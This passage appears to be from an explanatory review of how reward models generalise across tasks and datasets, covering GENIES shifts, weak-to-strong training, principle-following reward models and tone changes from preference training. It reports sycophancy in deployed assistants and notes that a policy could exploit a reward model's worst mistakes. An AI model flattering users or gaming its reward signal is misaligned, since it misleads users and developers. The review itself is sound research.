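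When an instruction asked for a wrong answer to a science question, the reward model trained on the broad mixture scored the wrong answer higher in only about 10% of pairs, by the same kind of calculation from the published figures. The Python-trained model did so in 42%. Broader training data made the reward model worse at scoring these pairs, probably because the labels for every exam question in the mixture favored the correct answer. "Prefer correct answers" and "do what the instruction asks" fit those labels equally well, and the reward model learned something closer to the first.

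Sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, later became a problem in deployed assistants. In these tests, it depended heavily on the training data. The reward model trained on the broad mixture scored about 42% on the test in the last row of the table, below chance, while the one trained on abstract puzzles scored 94%. Replacing six of the 650 training examples with examples from the sycophancy test greatly raised the mixture-trained model's accuracy. This suggests that its original preference was probably weak, but developers can add such examples only if they know what to look for.

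A learned preference for short answers was much harder to correct. The better response was always the shorter one in one source and always the longer one in the target. The reward model chose the shorter response almost every time, so its accuracy on the target was close to zero. This continued even when 10% of its training examples came from the target. The team suggests that the network may have memorised the exceptions before unlearning the rule.

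### From creative writing to biology

One shift directly tests whether a preference for style learned on one task carries over to another. The reward model is trained on creative writing and tested on a set called "biology with literary style". Clymer and colleagues list this shift among the tests for spurious cues, which are features that happen to accompany the better response in the training data. If the better stories have richer prose, a reward model could learn to score rich prose highly, and then score an ornate answer about cell division above a plain and more useful one.

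The team plotted the result in a chart of all 69 shifts but gave no figure for it in the text or tables. They later built a benchmark from 15 varied shifts on which ordinary training did badly, and left this one out. The omission is very weak evidence that the reward model did fairly well here, because the benchmark also leaves out the requests for unhelpful answers, on which the history-trained model scored 12%. The source seems sound, since a student who checked 25 of the creative-writing examples agreed with the label every time.

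### Why the predictable response tends to win

Across the 69 shifts, the reward models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.7 with that of an untrained baseline that always picks the response with the lower perplexity. No one had trained the reward models to match this baseline. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is e to the power of the negative average log probability per token, so it is 2 if each token had a probability of one half and 10 if each had a probability of one tenth.

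The reward model also tended to make the same mistakes as a method that always picks the more predictable response. The two picked the same response in 70% of the target examples, while the reward model picked the one that followed the instruction in only 66%. Predictability was therefore a better guide to the reward model's choice than whether a response followed the instruction. If the two had made unrelated mistakes across the whole set of examples, they could have agreed at most 66% of the time.

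This is odd, because a reward model has no built-in bias towards predictable text. A policy produces likely text by default, but a reward model only outputs a score, and training it on reversed labels would reverse its scores.

The attainable accuracy was close to 100% on most targets and had almost no correlation with the accuracy the reward models reached. This rules out an explanation Clymer and colleagues considered, that the baseline's accuracy simply indicates which tasks LLaMA understood.

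A more natural idea is that the reward models learned to favor predictable responses as a shortcut. An answer can be wrong in more ways than it can be right, so wrong answers tend to be less predictable. The more predictable, lower-perplexity response was correct 78% of the time in the sources for the large shifts and 67% of the time in the sources for the tests of wrong lessons. A reward model could learn this rule from its labels and apply it everywhere.

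If so, the sources where the rule works best should produce the reward models that follow it most closely, but they barely did. The correlation between how well the rule worked on the source and how much its mistakes overlapped with the reward model's on the target was only 0.2. The team also trained reward models on sources where the lower-perplexity response was usually the wrong one. These reward models should have learned to favour surprising text and done badly wherever the rule did well. Instead, the correlation between the two accuracies disappeared without turning negative. The team did not consider this decisive, because many of the reversed sources were narrow. In the sycophancy data, for instance, the better responses often shared the same words, which the reward model could have learned to recognise instead.

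The individual results in the table also fit the shortcut badly. Training on Raven's matrices lowered accuracy on trick questions from the baseline's 37% to 13%, and raised accuracy on the sycophancy test from 52% to 94%. If predictability alone explained the results, both accuracies would have stayed near their baselines.

Clymer and colleagues leaned towards the explanation that training more easily picks out features that were common in pretraining, though they called their evidence for it weak. Web pages contain many helpful, agreeable people and many people who make typical human mistakes. A network that has learned to predict them represents such characters well, so a few hundred labels may select "a helpful, agreeable person" when the developers meant "follows the instruction". Text by such a character is also predictable, which would explain the correlation with perplexity even if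 the reward model never used perplexity as a rule.

Later work makes this more plausible. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model on Llama and another on Gemma. Given the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom". The underlying language models' word probabilities differed in the same way, including in versions that had only been pretrained. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on matched data, the difference faded slowly.

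So pretraining has effects on a reward model that training on preference labels does not remove. But these experiments concern single words about values and do not test whether a persona explains transfer between tasks. Anthropic has proposed a related account of assistants, the persona selection model, in which a language model can simulate many characters and the assistant is one of them.

### Attempts to train a better rule

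To see whether a different training method could draw out the intended rule, Clymer and colleagues compared seven methods on the 15 difficult shifts, without training on target examples. Their ordinary method, LoRA, adds a small set of weights to the network and trains only those. It achieved an average differential elicitation of 4%. The ceiling was about 48%, the score for a method that matched the attainable accuracy on every shift.

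The best method, Mass Mean Shift, reached 12% without changing the network. Researchers record the network's internal activity on the better and worse responses in the source, average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, like the sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues found in GPT-2. To judge a new pair of responses, they subtract the activity for one from the activity for the other and check whether the result points the same way. The method uses only the 48 parts of the network that best separate good responses from bad ones in the source.

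The figures for individual shifts average about 15% and 8% for the two methods, somewhat above the headline numbers. Almost all of the gap comes from two of the 15 shifts, the one from short to long responses and one of the sycophancy tests. On the other 13, the two averages are nearly identical, at about 10%. In the length test, Mass Mean Shift scored only a little above random guessing, and its gain came from no longer choosing the shorter response every time.

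The researchers also tried to isolate the idea of truth. After each response, they added a question about whether the responder had followed the instruction, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". Since the two versions have the same length, style and helpfulness, the difference in internal activity should mostly reflect which answer is true. A method built on such pairs reached 9%. On the length test, it chose the shorter response less often than ordinary training did, but it still scored slightly below random guessing. On the sycophancy test, it did worse than ordinary training.

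Even Mass Mean Shift was near or below chance on six of the 15 shifts. LoRA was more accurate than Mass Mean Shift when trained and tested on the same kind of data, at 94% against 86%, so a developer who checked only familiar examples would have chosen the method that transferred less well. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a single internal direction from recent reward models reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but did little to reduce sycophancy.

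### Larger and newer models

As the LLaMA models grew from 3 to 30 billion parameters, the reward models' accuracy rose faster than the untrained baseline's on tests that involved only a large shift from the training data. There was no average improvement on tests designed to expose wrong lessons from training. The larger reward models' mistakes also overlapped more with the baseline's, whereas the team had expected less overlap if larger models relied less on how predictable the text was.

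Results from small models helped predict those from larger ones. Across all 69 shifts, the accuracies of the 7-billion-parameter reward model correlated at 0.90 with those of the 30-billion-parameter one. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to test a dataset cheaply, but the models span only a factor of ten in size and come from 2023. Current models are far more capable, and developers have trained many of them specifically to detect awkward instructions.

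The study also tests only how reward models rank responses. Clymer and colleagues point out that a policy could still exploit a reward model's worst mistakes. For example, a reward model that was trained on Python and ranks history answers well might still give very high scores to a strange kind of history answer that doesn't appear in the test pairs.

Nobody seems to have repeated all the tests on newer models. Razin and colleagues used newer networks to compare implicit and explicit reward models, but did not test whether the models had learned wrong lessons. *Representation Preference Optimization*, an unfinished project by wassname, reuses two of the GENIES datasets to train and test language models. Training with DPO on the requests for unhelpful answers raised accuracy on similar requests from 6% to 90%, but lowered accuracy on a set about refusing illegal requests from 39% to 22%.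 Some variants that trained the network's internal activity directly scored 73% to 89% on that second set, while another scored 16%. Each result apparently comes from a single run, and wassname lists repeated runs as work still to do.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers to requests for advice, with labels that favoured the harmful answer. The model trained on medical pairs scored the harmful answer higher in 86% of pairs from other fields, such as law and home repairs, and the model trained on financial pairs did so in 95%. Transfer was uneven, and the medical model scored the harmful answer higher in only 55% of pairs about relationships.

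Both reward models chose the harmful answer more often than they would have by always choosing the less predictable answer. The original language model gave the harmful answer the higher probability per token in only 25% of pairs, so that rule would pick it about 75% of the time. The difference suggests that the reward models had learned something about the content of the advice.

The same experiment also trained language models on the same pairs, and their preferences shifted less than those of the reward models. Language models trained with DPO on medical pairs gave the harmful answer the higher probability in 67% of pairs from other fields, and those trained on financial pairs did so in 72%. For language models trained to imitate the harmful answers, the figures were 54% and 58%. A reward model can therefore carry a preference further into new subjects than a language model trained directly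 on the same labels. But these percentages only compare the probabilities of two prewritten answers, and a language model may write neither of them when it answers freely.

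## Reward models faced with unfamiliar datasets and differing preferences

Clymer and colleagues built most of their pairs so that one response followed the instruction and the other did not. Ordinary preference data are less tidy. Developers gather different prompts, generate responses with different models and give labellers different guidance, but several describe their data with the same word, such as "helpful". A reward model trained on one of these datasets and applied to another will encounter unfamiliar text, and perhaps also a different meaning of "helpful".

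### Three datasets called helpful

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on one dataset and tested them on others of the same kind, using three datasets for helpfulness and three for harmlessness. The helpfulness datasets differ a great deal in response length and labelling. The preferred response averages 56 tokens in Anthropic Helpful, 275 in UltraFeedback and 389 in HelpSteer3. People chose between two responses for Anthropic Helpful, several annotators graded each pair for HelpSteer3, and UltraFeedback's labels come from ratings by GPT-4.

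Most of the reward models in the study learned from another model's labels rather than directly from these. Le and colleagues wanted to know how well a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, which matters if AI systems produce work that people cannot judge. They trained a small "teacher" reward model on half of each dataset with its original labels, called gold labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and a larger "student" learned only from the teacher's labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on gold labels, the usual way to train a reward model. The table gives accuracies for the Llama models, with a teacher of 1 billion parameters and a student of 8 billion.

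| Trained on | Labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Gold | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | Teacher's | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Gold | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | Teacher's | 68.9% | 72.6% | 70.5% |
| UltraFeedback | Gold | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |
| UltraFeedback | Teacher's | 70.3% | 62.7% | 76.7% |

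With gold labels, the model trained on HelpSteer3 had an accuracy of 79.3% on its own test pairs but only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful. Some of that drop arises because Anthropic Helpful is harder to predict, since even a model trained on it reached only 72.6%. The HelpSteer3 model scored 11.0 points above chance (50%) on Anthropic Helpful, slightly less than half the 22.6-point gain of the model trained on that dataset. On UltraFeedback, the HelpSteer3 model achieved 86% of the gain over chance that came from training on UltraFeedback itself.

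The weak labels explain only a small part of these losses. Across the study's 24 transfers between datasets, counting both Llama and Qwen models, a model trained on another dataset's gold labels scored on average 5.2 points below one trained on the target's own. Students that learned from a teacher's labels in the standard way lost another 1.2 points, so about four-fifths of their shortfall would also arise in training on gold labels.

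That average combines very different results for the two kinds of preference. Calculated from the published accuracies, the gold-label shortfall is 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. Some harmlessness models did better on an unfamiliar dataset than the model trained on it. A Llama model trained on the RAIL dataset reached 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels reached 89.3%. The paper does not explain this. People may agree more about which response is dangerous than about which is helpful, but the datasets differ in so many ways that the study cannot isolate a cause.

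### Keeping the network close to its starting point

Le and colleagues mostly report gains over the teacher instead of raw accuracy. Write W for the teacher's accuracy and M for the student's, each measured on the source dataset S or the target T:

raw gain = M(S) − W(S)

out-of-domain gain = M(T) − W(T)

net transfer = M(T) − W(T) − max( 0, W(S) − M(S) )

The last measure subtracts any accuracy the student lost on the source, so a method cannot score well by trading accuracy on one dataset for accuracy on another. In a method called SEAM, the strong model writes reasons and the weak one picks the label. After training on HelpSteer3, for example, SEAM's student beat the teacher by 10.0 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored 15.7 points below it on HelpSteer3 itself, for a net transfer of −5.7.

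All three measures can make a poor student look good when its teacher is also poor. For example, the HelpSteer3 student in the table has a positive net transfer of 1.5 points to Anthropic Helpful, although its accuracy there is only 4.4 points better than guessing.

The team suspected that training on one dataset pulls the network's internal representations towards features peculiar to that dataset. Their remedy, ANCHOR, adds a penalty to the loss:

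penalty = λ · (average squared distance between the student's internal activity and a frozen copy's)

The frozen copy is the same network before reward training. The average covers every token of both responses at the final layer. This resembles the KL penalty, but applied to the reward model's internal activations. The team set λ to 0.0001 after larger values worked less well.

For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%. The student also chose the best of four UltraFeedback responses 48.9% of the time, up from 45.2%. The improvement across all 24 transfers was smaller. The average shortfall fell from 6.4 points to 5.5, close to the 5.2 points that models trained on gold labels lose. ANCHOR therefore seems to have removed most of the loss caused by weak labels but little of the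 loss caused by the change of dataset. The published comparisons do not add the penalty to gold-label training, so they do not show whether it would help an ordinary reward model.

The clearest failure was the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The small teacher and the student without the penalty both scored 59.4%, while the student with the penalty scored 56.8%. A stronger penalty lowered this to 54.3%, and applying it to the middle layers gave 55.4%. Even with gold labels, the student scored only 58.4%, below its smaller teacher. The two datasets may disagree about some answers, in which case learning one standard more thoroughly can make a model worse at the other.

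### Margin and connectivity

Is there a way to tell in advance which comparisons will be useful elsewhere? Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that two quantities limit how badly a reward model can do on new pairs. The first is the margin, the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt:

Δ_r(x; y, y′) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′)

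A reward model whose estimate of the margin is off by 0.6 still ranks a pair correctly if the true margin is 1.0, but it could reverse the order if the true margin is 0.3.

The second quantity, connectivity, measures how well the training pairs limit errors on the test pairs. Take any two reward models f and g that the training method could produce, and compare how much they disagree on each set:

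connectivity = minimum over f and g of [ average of (Δ_f − Δ_g)² on training pairs ] / [ average of (Δ_f − Δ_g)² on test pairs ]

Suppose a reward model scores replies only by friendliness and length, and the training pairs differ a lot in friendliness but hardly at all in length. Two reward models could then score friendliness the same way, while one rewards length and the other penalizes it, and both would fit the training labels almost equally well. Connectivity is 0.01 if length has a variance of 0.01 in the training pairs and 1 in the test pairs, and friendliness has the same variance in both and is independent of length. Connectivity is 1 when the training and test pairs come from the same distribution.

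The two quantities combine in a lower limit on accuracy, which holds with high probability for any positive number k:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C / (k² · connectivity)

C falls as the number of labels grows, and rises as the reward model becomes more flexible. Halving connectivity doubles the amount subtracted. In tests on artificial data, accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing better comparisons helped only when the margins were already large enough.

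Pukdee and colleagues then trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection, from which Le and colleagues took both Anthropic Helpful and its harmlessness counterpart. SHP contains Reddit posts with pairs of replies, and readers' votes determine which reply is preferred.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to UltraFeedback | Accuracy |
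|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 0.00033 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.00009 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 0.00151 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 0.00090 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins but beat HH-RLHF by more than four points. The proposed explanation is that SHP covers more of the differences that matter in UltraFeedback, whose pairs mostly contrast better and worse answers to general requests. SHP's replies to Reddit posts also vary in how well they explain something and how complete they are. HH-RLHF puts much of its emphasis on safety, so many of its pairs contrast a harmful reply with a harmless one. SHP's connectivity was almost five times that of HH-RLHF.

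The explanation is plausible, but four datasets are a weak test of it. PKU-SafeRLHF scored lower than HH-RLHF on both margin and connectivity, yet its accuracy was about the same. UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test pairs should be close to 1 by definition, but the estimate is 0.0009, below SHP's. The calculation uses the worst value across thousands of directions in the network's internal activity, so a limited sample probably distorts it. The table also reports the margins the reward models learned, whereas the theorem concerns the true margins, which nobody can observe. Another reward model, rather than people, supplied the test labels.

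Connectivity is also limited as a guide to transfer because it depends only on which responses are compared, not on which one was preferred. Reversing every label in SHP would leave its connectivity to UltraFeedback unchanged, but the reward model's accuracy would collapse. The theory assumes that one true score governs both datasets, so it can be used to detect missing comparisons but not differences in preferences.

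### When the best answer depends on who is asking

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, directly test how reward models handle differences in taste. Their benchmark has 1,097 items, each with four responses to the same basic request. The responses differ in formality, length, technical language, objectivity and organisation. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt describing a situation in which that response would be the best choice, and two paraphrases of the prompt, so each item has twelve prompts.

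In one item, the question is what armed robbery is. In the first prompt, someone preparing documents for a criminal case wants "a precise, objective definition", and the right answer is two formal sentences. In the second, someone has to explain the crime to teenagers at a community workshop, and the right answer is long and chatty. In the third, the person wants the basics without legal jargon, and in the fourth, a detailed legal analysis.

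Suppose a reward model scores the short definition in the first prompt at 1.4, the chatty explanation at −0.3, the plain one at 0.2 and the legal analysis at 1.9. The right answer, the short definition, outscores two of the three others, so the model's pairwise accuracy on this prompt is 67%. Its best-of-N accuracy is 0%, because this stricter measure requires the right answer to outscore all three. Random guessing would average 50% on the first measure and 25% on the second.

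A reward model that always favoured the same kind of answer would do no better than guessing. If it always put the legal analysis first, it would be right for the fourth prompt and wrong for the other three, an accuracy of 25%. In earlier benchmarks, such a model could do well.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models and prompted judges. The best score was 49.27%, about a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and came from Qwen3-235B, a general language model asked to rank the four responses. The best model trained specifically to give rewards, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork series, scored 49.16%. One older reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 25.2%, as if the stated preference had no effect on its scores. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 project scored 39.3%, compared with 31.1% for the implicit reward of the project's DPO model.

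The benchmark also measures whether a model ranks the four responses identically for all three phrasings of a prompt. The Skywork model did so 58% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16%. Consistency means little without accuracy, because the fixed-taste model above would score 100%. The comparison may also be unfair to Qwen3-235B, since the responses appeared in a new random order each time it ranked them, which could explain some of its inconsistency.

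The 49.27% may understate what a prompted model can do. The judge's instructions were to check whether an answer "directly and comprehensively" addressed the query and whether it was accurate and useful. They did not mention matching the style to the situation, and "comprehensively" favors answers longer than a two-sentence definition. Some of the prompted models that scored each response from 1 to 10 did worse than chance, with Llama 3.1 8B at 9.6%. This is probably because they often gave several responses the same score, and a tie counts as a failure.

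It is also unclear how high a careful person would score, because the researchers report no human accuracy. Other language models checked that each prompt suited its response, and the researchers inspected a fifth of the items. In the armed-robbery item, the workshop prompt calls for the possible consequences of the crime. The chatty response, as printed, omits them, while the legal analysis mentions long prison sentences, so a reader could reasonably find neither ideal. All the prompts and responses are also machine-written, and real users may express their preferences less clearly or not at all.

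### Giving the reward model a written criterion

If one reward model cannot suit everybody, developers could collect new labels for every purpose, but that is expensive. The main alternative is to train a reward model to apply any criterion given to it in writing. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, built such a model from Qwen3-8B. It takes a written principle, a prompt and several responses, writes out its reasoning, then scores and ranks the responses.

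The team wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, such as preferring an encouraging tone or clear language without jargon. They used 150 for training and kept 50 for testing. On the unseen principles, RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for the original Qwen3-8B and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. Three conventional reward models scored between 63.0% and 71.4%. RewardAnything scored about 82% on both tone and style, and did as well on these principles as on the others.

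This is good evidence that a reward model can apply a criterion it was not trained on, but only part of its accuracy comes from using the principle. A version trained and tested without any principles still scored 67.4%, about 14 points lower. The ten language models that wrote the responses were all meant to follow the principle, so the more capable ones probably wrote better answers by almost any standard, and a reward model could often choose correctly by judging general quality. Judging general quality doesn't help in *RMGAP*, because each response is right for one prompt and wrong for the rest.

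The correct rankings came from four AI judges, including GPT-4.1, so GPT-4.1's score partly measures agreement with itself. RewardAnything also learned from rankings that AI judges had produced in much the same way. Two people checked each test ranking, and the team kept only those that both accepted. This removes clear mistakes but is a weaker test than having people rank the responses themselves.

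When the team trained the same model to imitate the correct rankings instead of using reinforcement learning, its accuracy on unseen principles fell to 62.3%, below that of Qwen3-8B without this extra training. They suggest that imitation led the model to memorise the training examples.

The wording of a principle also affects accuracy. Yu and colleagues tried different principles on pairs in which a short correct answer competes with a long wrong one. A principle to judge only correctness gave 82.5% accuracy, while one that weighted length and correctness equally did much worse. Merely listing accuracy and detail as goals could work less well than saying that good responses are preferred, apparently because the model then had to rank the goals itself. Developers who write principles therefore need to anticipate conflicts between them.

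The team also trained a policy against RewardAnything, using 2,000 prompts and one new principle: refuse harmful requests gently, suggest alternatives and avoid refusing harmless requests. This policy refused slightly fewer safe requests than one trained in the same way against a Skywork reward model, and it offered an alternative more often when it did refuse. This is a single case, and GPT-4.1 judged the quality of the text, so it remains unclear how well a written principle works under the heavy optimisation that degraded the Reddit summaries.

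*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes its own principles for judging responses. It reads a prompt and its responses, writes principles suited to that request, then criticises each response and scores it from 1 to 10. Developers can run the model several times and add up the scores, so that each response's total reflects several sets of principles. A second model can filter out poor judgements before the scores are added.

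Before training DeepSeek-GRM, the team tested whether principles help. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was 76.1% accurate without principles, 75.9% with principles it wrote itself and 77.8% with a filtered selection. For Gemma-2-27B, the model they built DeepSeek-GRM on, the figures were 59.1%, 64.0% and 68.0%. But the filter kept only principles that had led to the correct answer, so the gains from filtered principles show how much principles could help if the good ones were already known.

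Training is meant to supply that knowledge. DeepSeek-GRM receives a reward of 1 if its scores put the labelled best response first and −1 otherwise, whichever principles it used. It therefore learns to write principles that justify the labellers' choices, so it still reflects their preferences even though its reasoning is now visible. The approach can adapt to different requests, such as a poem and a bug report. It is less useful when two people type the same request but want different answers, unless their prompts state what each wants. Yu and colleagues make a similar objection.

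Reward models that write out their reasons can also get worse at one subject when trained on another. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 96.4% on mathematics and from 86.8% to 91.6% on code, but fell from 71.9% to 68.9% on safety. Adding code to the training data lowered safety accuracy slightly further, and it recovered only when the team also trained on safety data. Training a separate specialist for each subject and then teaching one model to imitate all three worked better, but this still requires labels from every subject.

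## Changes of emotional tone in chat, summaries and fiction

The 2019 story policies became cheerful because labellers picked cheerful text. In most preference training, labellers instead choose the more helpful, accurate or harmless response, and any change in emotional tone is a side effect. The evidence is mixed on whether this side effect makes text more positive, even though people tend to like pleasant text. Anthropic's 2022 assistant wrote more positively than the plain language model, while a model trained in several stages wrote more neutral fiction. Summaries may have lost both strongly positive and strongly negative feeling.

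Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the average sentiment of a model's texts with the range of sentiment. Training can change the average, and it can also narrow the range, making very sad and very happy texts rarer. The table shows made-up scores for five stories, on a scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive).

| | Five scores | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −0.6, −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 |
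| Higher average, same range | −0.3, 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Same average, smaller range | −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Higher average, smaller range | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 |

In the last row, every story is mildly pleasant and the happiest one is less happy than before training. Training has made the stories happier on average but less varied in tone, so a researcher who measured only the average or only the variance would miss one of these changes. The policy that ended every story at a wedding party probably belongs in this row.

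The scale can also link the two quantities. If a classifier scores texts from 0 to 1 and their average is m, the variance cannot exceed m(1 − m). This limit is 0.25 when the average is 0.5 and 0.09 when the average is 0.9, so a large enough rise in the average must reduce the measured range.

In practice, average sentiment can also differ while the spread stays almost the same. *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026) reports the sentiment of each turn when people and a language model wrote stories together. The model's turns averaged 0.004 and the people's −0.089, with standard deviations of 0.397 and 0.403. This compares a model with people, so it doesn't show whether preference training caused the difference.

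### Sentiment towards racial and religious groups

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from Anthropic. Labellers held open-ended conversations with it and chose between two replies at each step. In some conversations, they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In others, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, including toxic language, and picked the more harmful reply, which the team then treated as the worse one. Unlike InstructGPT, the assistant did not first learn to imitate written answers, so comparing it with a plain language model comes closer than most comparisons to isolating the effect of preference training.

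To measure sentiment, the team had the models finish sentences about members of racial or religious groups, such as "The Atheist man was very", and scored the results with a classifier. Each prompt was a short conversation in which a person asks for help finishing the sentence and the assistant cheerfully agrees. The preference-trained models wrote much more positively than the plain ones, and sentiment rose for every group.

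The classifier was DistilBERT, a small language model, trained on SST-2, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. One completion described an atheist man as sceptical of religious dogma and said he based his values on reason and observation. Many readers would find that respectful, but the classifier scored it close to zero, the negative end of the scale. Bai and colleagues suspect that errors like this explain the low scores for atheists. In a film review, words like "skeptical" and "critical" probably signal a bad film, so this may be another case of a classifier failing on a kind of text it was not trained on.

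Sentiment can rise for every group without the model treating the groups more equally. Suppose sentences about one group average 0.3 and sentences about another average 0.5. If training raises these averages to 0.7 and 0.9, the gap is still 0.2. If it raises them to 0.95 and 0.97, the gap almost disappears, but perhaps only because the scale stops at 1. Bai and colleagues found it hard to say whether bias between groups had changed.

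Their test of gender bias suggests that a model's associations can persist when its tone changes. The preference-trained models' associations between occupations and gender correlated very strongly with those of the underlying language models. The large preference-trained models closely resembled a plain language model sampled at a lower temperature, which favours its most probable words.

These results are weak evidence about the tone of other text. Labellers had marked down toxic replies, which is close to rewarding kinder descriptions of religious groups. A model could learn to describe these groups more kindly without becoming more cheerful about other subjects, such as the weather or a failed exam.

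### Chat models that became gloomier or calmer

Sofroniew and colleagues found a shift in the other direction in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much later Anthropic model. In both the pretrained model and the finished one, they measured which of the emotion representations described earlier were active just before the assistant began its reply. Training increased the activity of representations such as "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy". It reduced "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic", but also "spiteful". On average, the assistant's tone became less positive and less intense.

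The shifts in tone were similar across subjects, with a correlation of 0.90 between those on neutral questions and those on emotionally difficult ones. In one example, a user calls the assistant the wisest AI they have ever met and basically perfect. The pretrained model begins by replying that it is flattered, while the finished model replies that such praise makes it a bit uncomfortable. The researchers suggest that training moved the assistant away from both gushing agreement and hostility.

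The results from 2022 and 2026 do not contradict each other. Bai and colleagues scored sentences about groups of people, while Sofroniew and colleagues measured the model's internal activity before it replied to a user. Anthropic's training also changed between the two studies, and the later comparison covers all training after pretraining, not just preference training.

Emotional tone can shift in opposite directions even among models of the same generation. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave chat models problems such as unsolvable number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. Another language model rated the frustration in each reply from 0 to 10. After seven rejections, more than 70% of the replies from Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5, with lines such as "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem." For models outside Google's Gemma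 and Gemini families, the figure was below 1%.

To find out when this tendency arose, the researchers compared pretrained and finished versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Pretrained models don't reliably behave like assistants, so the team had every model continue the same partly written replies. The pretrained versions expressed similar amounts of frustration. When the opening was still calm, the finished Gemma model expressed high frustration in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for its pretrained version and none for the finished Qwen and OLMo models. So training after pretraining made Gemma express more distress and the other two less. The team had no access to Gemma's training data and could not say which stage was responsible.

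They compared supervised fine-tuning with preference training as ways to reduce frustration in Gemma's replies. They first trained Gemma to imitate 650 calm replies to number puzzles, mixed with ordinary instruction data. This did not reduce frustration, and one variant slightly increased it. They then used DPO on 280 pairs of replies, in which the calm reply was preferred and the frustrated one rejected. This reduced the share of highly frustrated replies across all the tests from 35% to 0.3%.

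The DPO training used only number puzzles, but the learned preference about tone carried over to factual questions, matters of opinion and ordinary user requests. DPO probably did better than imitation partly because it also trains against the frustrated replies. However, the two runs also differed in their data and settings, so the comparison does not isolate that effect. When the researchers started the DPO model in the middle of an extremely frustrated reply, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated.

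### Fiction with less conflict and surprise

*Narrative Flattening*, the 2026 study with the adapted emotion classifier, provides the most detailed evidence on how each stage of training affects stories. The researchers used four versions of the same 32-billion-parameter OLMo model: the pretrained base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after DPO, and the final model after reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards (RLVR). Preference training takes place between the SFT and DPO versions.

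The researchers cut off short stories after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of their sentences and had each model write five continuations, which they compared with the author's own ending. The largest set was 3,023 stories that *The New Yorker* published between 1945 and 2019. The classifier assigned each sentence one of 28 labels, which the researchers grouped into families such as "conflict", which covers anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust. The table gives the percentage of sentences in each family for the *New Yorker* stories, leaving out a small mixed group.

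| Emotion | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Fear and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The base model wrote far more conflict and surprise than the human authors, and the final model wrote far less. Conflict fell by 39 percentage points, 36 of them during supervised fine-tuning. Surprise and curiosity fell by 19.5 points, 12.4 of them during preference training with DPO.

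Preference training did not make these stories happier. Between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, warmth rose by 1.2 points, but sadness rose by 2.0 and fear by 1.6. A crude measure of average sentiment, the share of warm sentences minus the combined share of conflict, fear and sadness, barely changed (from −23.7 to −23.9), while neutral sentences became more common. The human endings scored −30.2. The final model's endings were a little less negative because they contained less anger, not because they contained more joy. The warmth figures are unreliable, since in a test the classifier recognised only one of 19 sentences labelled as caring.

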